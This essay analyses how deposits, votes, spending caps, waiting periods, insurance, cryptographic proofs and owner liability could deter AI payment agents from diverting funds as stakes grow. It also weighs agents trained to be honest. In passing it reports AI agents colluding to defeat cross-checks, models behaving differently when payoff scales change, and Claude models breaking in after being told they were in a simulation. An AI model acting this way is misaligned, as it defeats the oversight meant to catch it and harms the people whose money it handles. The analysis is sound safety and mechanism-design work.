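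They called for tests of AI agents using commitment devices under realistic incentives. Researchers have since tested language models with contracts, mediators and deposits, but mostly with imaginary money. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, survey what developers use. They find that agents use blockchains mainly for payments, and their security still comes largely from training and filters on what models can do. They consider economic penalties for misbehaving agents a promising area for research.

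To compare the proposed designs, suppose a company hires another firm's AI agent to pay its suppliers. The payments are $100 each at first and $1 million each later. The agent's owner could keep a whole payment by having the agent divert it.

### Deposits tied to the value at risk

The most direct response is to make the deposit grow with the payment. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a rule of this kind for a marketplace where AI agents from different owners work together. Let $V$ be the value of a project, $f$ the share of it that a cheat could take, $p$ the probability of detection and $r$ the share of the deposit $D$ that a caught cheat loses. The deposit is large enough if

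$$prD > fV$$

To estimate $p$, they assume that three agents do each task separately and that the system accepts a result when two of them agree. In their estimate, an honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation, and each agent has a 12% chance of being willing to collude.

| Agents willing to collude | Probability | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 27.9% | 75% |
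| 2 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0% |

Once two agents collude, they control the vote, and the honest agent can't change the result even if it notices the cheating. The overall chance of detection is 80.5%, and an agent caught cheating loses 33% of its deposit. For the expected loss to match the gain, the deposit has to be about 3.76 times what the agent could take by cheating. The payments agent would need a deposit of $376 for a $100 payment and $3.76 million for a $1 million payment.

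An honest owner gets the deposit back. If capital costs 10% a year and the deposit is locked for a day, the cost is about 10 cents on the small payment and $1,030 on the large one, or 0.1% of each payment. But finding $3.76 million is much harder than finding $376, and Ruan and Zhang warn that only well-funded operators may be able to take on high-value work. Confiscating the whole deposit would let a $1.24 million deposit carry the same penalty as the $3.76 million one, so honest owners would tie up a third as much money.

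These figures come from assumed probabilities, which Ruan and Zhang plan to check in experiments. The deposits in their prototype are far smaller. The lowest is worth about 38 cents and deters cheating only if the gain is below about 10 cents.

The 12% is the weakest assumption, because the paper's formula bases it on how much agents pay to register, not on the size of the prize. If $1 million tempted half of all agents to collude, the chance of detection would fall to 39% and the deposit would have to be about $7.8 million. The agents that check each other may also run the same model and miss the same things. In the worst case, that lowers detection to 48% and raises the deposit to $6.3 million. Using five agents instead of three raises detection to 93%, but takes two-thirds more computing.

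Some cheating may escape every check, such as running up computing charges while returning the right answer. No deposit can deter that.

The people who impose the penalties also need a reason to be honest. Ruan and Zhang suggest a panel of seven, each with a deposit worth a seventh of the project's value, so that bribing the necessary five would cost at least 71% of that value. They consider this enough to make bribery irrational. But in their rule for the riskiest tasks, they assume that a cheat can take the project's full value. Someone who had diverted $1 million could pay five panel members $714,000 in total and keep the rest, so the panel's deposits would have to be larger too.

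### Votes that cost more to corrupt

If the company and the agent's owner disagree about whether a payment was correct, they could let token holders settle it by vote. In the Polymarket dispute over Ukraine, voters kept their tokens even though the result was wrong. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015) describes a betting platform on which lying should destroy the liar's tokens.

Anyone who disagrees with a reported result can challenge it by staking tokens. If the stakes on a dispute grow large enough, the currency splits into a separate version for each possible answer. Holders make one irreversible choice among the versions, and bets are paid out according to the version that attracts the most tokens. Peterson and colleagues expect tokens in a false version to become worthless, because nobody will bet on a platform whose voters have lied.

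They assume that at least a fifth of all tokens will move to the true version. An attacker must sacrifice tokens worth a fifth of the total to outvote these holders. The attacker could gain all the money in unsettled bets, plus an allowance of half that amount for bets elsewhere that depend on the same results. To make an attack unprofitable, a fifth of the tokens' value must exceed 1.5 times the money in unsettled bets, so the tokens must be worth more than 7.5 times that money.

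Under this rule, a dispute over $100 needs tokens worth $750, and a dispute over $1 million needs tokens worth $7.5 million. A successful attacker could decide every open dispute at once, so a hundred disputes over $1 million each would need tokens worth $750 million.

The ratio depends heavily on its assumptions. If only a tenth of the tokens moved to the true version, the ratio would double to 15. If the false tokens also kept half their value, it would be 30. But if more than half of all tokens moved to the true version, an attacker could not win however much they spent.

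*Augur* changes its fees every week to help maintain the ratio. When the tokens are worth too little, fees rise by up to a third each week, which should make the tokens more valuable and discourage new bets. This is too slow for a sudden increase in betting, such as before a popular sporting event, because fees would take about eight weeks to rise tenfold. Speculators who expect higher fees might buy tokens sooner, but this isn't guaranteed.

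The bets placed elsewhere are harder to deal with because, as Peterson and colleagues concede, nobody can know their total, so nobody can be certain that the tokens are worth enough. AI agents that relied on a shared voting system would have the same problem if outsiders could bet on its decisions. A split can also prevent any other dispute from being settled for 60 days.

### Caps and waiting periods

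A cap limits the gain from cheating instead of raising the penalty. Allen and colleagues consider spending caps and rate limits well suited to agents that pay on a blockchain, where no operator can reverse a fraudulent payment. Under the AgentCity rule, a deposit of $376 would let an agent have up to $100 outstanding at any time.

Paying in capped instalments is slow. If someone has to confirm each payment before the next one is made, and confirming takes a day, paying $1 million in instalments of $100 takes 27 years. With a deposit of $37,600 and a cap of $10,000 per payment, it takes 100 days. The company could raise the cap as the agent built up a good record, but an owner who was waiting to cheat on a large payment would build up the same record.

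A cap on individual payments is useless if the agent can send all 10,000 instalments at once. The cap has to apply to the total outstanding against the same deposit, including payments by copies of the agent. Even a cap on the total limits only what the agent spends, so the agent could still sell the company's bank details.

Allen and colleagues also describe circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when its spending looks unusual. A breaker might stop a series of small thefts after the first few, but it is less useful against a single theft of $1 million, which may be complete before the breaker trips.

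Waiting periods can protect large payments more cheaply. In *STAKESURE*, Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) propose that anyone who receives a payment on a proof-of-stake blockchain should wait a set time before doing anything irreversible. If no conflicting record appears during the wait, users will agree that the payment happened and will reject any conflicting record that appears later. The length of the wait depends on how quickly users can reach agreement, not on the size of the payment. At an annual interest rate of 5%, a one-day wait costs about one cent on $100 and $137 on $1 million.

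Payments between two blockchains need a longer wait, because an attacker may be able to keep evidence of a conflict off the receiving blockchain for a while.

This protects a supplier whose payment might be reversed, but it doesn't protect the company from an agent that pays the wrong account. The company could guard against that by holding each payment for a day while someone checks it. A person can reasonably spend an hour on a $1 million payment but not on each of 10,000 payments of $100, so this safeguard is more practical at high stakes.

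### Insurance paid from the cheats' deposits

A deterrent doesn't compensate victims if an attacker strikes anyway, out of malice or by miscalculation. Deb and colleagues propose paying victims from confiscated deposits instead of destroying the money.

The paper first considers how much insurance a blockchain needs. In June 2023, Ethereum's deposits were worth $33 billion, far less than the assets on it, which were worth about $410 billion. But most of those assets are not at risk from an attacker who rewrites recent history. If two people swap tokens on Ethereum and an attacker reverses the swap, both get their original tokens back. The attacker profits only if the reversed payment has already caused something that the blockchain can't undo, such as an exchange paying out dollars. Even then, the exchange is at risk only if it pays before the waiting period ends.

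An exchange that doesn't want to wait could buy insurance for the amount at risk. It would have to buy it two periods in advance, so that an attacker couldn't reverse the purchase as well. If validators then signed two conflicting records, the protocol would use their deposits to pay the exchange. Total coverage can't exceed a third of all deposits, because validators could create the conflict by putting only that much at risk. Insuring a $1 million payment therefore takes at least $3 million in deposits across the network.

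Insurance cover could grow with the stakes without anyone setting its level. If customers wanted more cover than the deposits could support, its price would rise, and the higher income for validators would attract new deposits. In the meantime, customers who couldn't buy cover would have to wait before acting on a payment. The recipient of a $1 billion transfer would pay much more for insurance than the recipient of a $10 one, even though the larger transfer might need no more computing.

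A group of validators could abuse the scheme by buying all the insurance itself, because it would then get its own deposits back after an attack. Deb and colleagues therefore propose destroying part of every confiscated deposit. If that part were a tenth, a self-insured group that lost $10 million would recover $9 million. The $1 million loss would have to be enough to deter it from robbing customers who had no insurance.

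The scheme also works only if the protocol can confiscate the deposits, and a coalition holding two-thirds of them can prevent that. So the scheme could fail in the largest attacks, when customers would need it most. Payouts in the blockchain's own currency may also be worth less by then. If the currency fell by 30%, a customer who had lost $1 million would receive currency worth $700,000.

This insurance wouldn't cover a payment that the agent diverted, because it pays only when validators sign conflicting records. That limit makes false claims almost impossible, since the signatures prove the violation. Insurance against dishonest agents would need someone to judge each claim, and an agent's owner might stage a theft from an accomplice to collect the payout.

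### Proof in place of punishment

A contract can instead withhold money until it receives proof that the agent followed the rules. This is a hard commitment, so a larger prize doesn't weaken it as long as the proof is sound.

Allen and colleagues describe several ways to prove that an agreed AI model produced a particular decision. One is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that can show this without revealing the model or its input. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that producing one for a model the size of GPT-2, which was tiny by then, took 10 to 20 times as long as running the model. Proofs for large language models have become more practical since, but Allen and colleagues still call the technology early-stage and say producing a proof can take orders of magnitude longer than running the model.

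The cost of a proof depends on the model, not on the size of the payment. A $50 proof would add 50% to the cost of a $100 payment but only 0.005% to the cost of a $1 million payment. Proofs could therefore become practical for large payments long before they are practical for small ones.

Special hardware is much cheaper. A protected area of a chip runs the program and signs a statement of what it ran. The company has to trust the manufacturer and hope nobody has broken into the chip. An attacker gains more from breaking in as the payments grow.

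A third method accepts the agent's result provisionally and lets others challenge it. If two parties disagree, a contract repeatedly halves the calculation to find the first step on which their results differ, and then runs only that step. For a calculation with a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds. Blockchain services such as Arbitrum already use the method for ordinary programs. It is harder to use for AI models because different chips can give slightly different numbers for the same calculation, so two honest parties may disagree. Researchers are trying to make the calculations exactly repeatable or to agree on how much difference to accept. The method still relies on a deposit, which the liar loses, and on someone checking the result.

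A proof that a model ran correctly doesn't show that its input was true. If a thief sends a forged invoice with new bank details, an honest model may pay the thief and still produce a valid proof. Software can confirm that a document came from the supplier's website, but not that the information on the website is correct.

A simpler rule would prevent many of these thefts. The contract could pay only accounts the company had approved in advance. The agent could not then send $1 million to its owner, whatever its reasons. Thieves would try to add their own accounts to the list, but a company changes its suppliers' bank details so rarely that a person could check each change.

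Protected hardware may also help with the secret parameters that worried Sun and colleagues. Under one proposal, a language model inside the hardware would inspect an agent's private code and publish a safety score. Other agents could confirm which code the model had inspected without seeing that code. Allen and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how reliable such inspections are, especially if a developer has written the code to deceive the model.

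### Making the owner responsible

AgentCity also ties every agent to a human owner who bears the penalties, so the company could sue the owner. A lawsuit that wouldn't be worthwhile over $100 may well be over $1 million, and the cost of a court system doesn't have to rise in proportion to the sums it protects.

But if the agent belongs to a shell company with only $10,000, the threat of a lawsuit deters little more than a $10,000 deposit would. A company trusting the agent with $1 million would first need to know who owned it and how much the owner could pay.

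Regulators may have nobody to hold responsible if no person directs an AI agent's payments. Allen and colleagues explain that financial regulation applies mostly to the businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that holds its own keys and pays other agents directly may not use any of those businesses.

Some outside control remains even then. Most automated payments between agents use stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar. The largest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and have done so to enforce sanctions. A thief might still exchange the tokens for another currency before the issuer freezes them.

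For the $1 million payments, the company would probably do better with a list of approved accounts, a day's delay for a human check and a contract with a solvent owner than with a $3.76 million deposit. These precautions cost almost the same whatever the size of the payment. They would be too slow and expensive for $100 payments, where a $376 deposit is reasonable.

### Agents trained to be honest

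All of these designs assume that someone will cheat if they gain from it. An AI agent might instead be honest because of how its developers trained it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have and explains why. According to Allen and colleagues, Anthropic uses this document as a key part of training.

If this training works as intended, the model would refuse to divert $1 million for the same reason it would refuse to divert $100. Its honesty would require nothing extra at high stakes and would also prevent cheating that no check can detect, which deposits can't do. The die-rolling experiments suggest this is possible, since people were mostly honest even when nobody could catch them lying.

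The company still needs evidence that the model has these values and will act on them when the payments are large. A good record with $100 payments is weak evidence of that.

The evidence needed also grows with the stakes. Suppose the company accepts an average loss of 10 cents per payment. If each payment is $100, the agent can steal at most one in 1,000, and the company would need about 3,000 honest payments in a row to be 95% confident that the agent steals less often than that. If each payment is $1 million, the agent can steal at most one in 10 million, and the company would need about 30 million honest payments in a row for the same confidence.

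Nobody can run that many tests with real money. Developers can simulate them, but the results are useful only if the model behaves the same way when the money is real. The payoff-scaling experiments give some reason to doubt that it will, since some models behaved differently when researchers changed only the scale of the numbers. The break-ins by Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation also give some reason for doubt.

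Researchers could also look inside the model for evidence of why it refuses to steal. If they could reliably identify the reason, they would not need millions of trials to infer how it would behave with $1 million at stake. Without such a method, the company has to rely on tests and the developer's account of the training.

Even strong evidence about a model isn't enough to justify trusting a particular agent, because the agent's owner could retrain the model, give it dishonest instructions or replace it. Protected hardware could help by confirming which model and instructions the agent is using. Evidence about one honest model would then help everyone who dealt with a copy of it, although any hidden flaw would affect all the copies.

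Without that confirmation, the company needs some other assurance that the owner won't replace the honest model. A deposit could provide it, but the owner would gain a whole payment by switching models, so the deposit would again have to grow with the payments.
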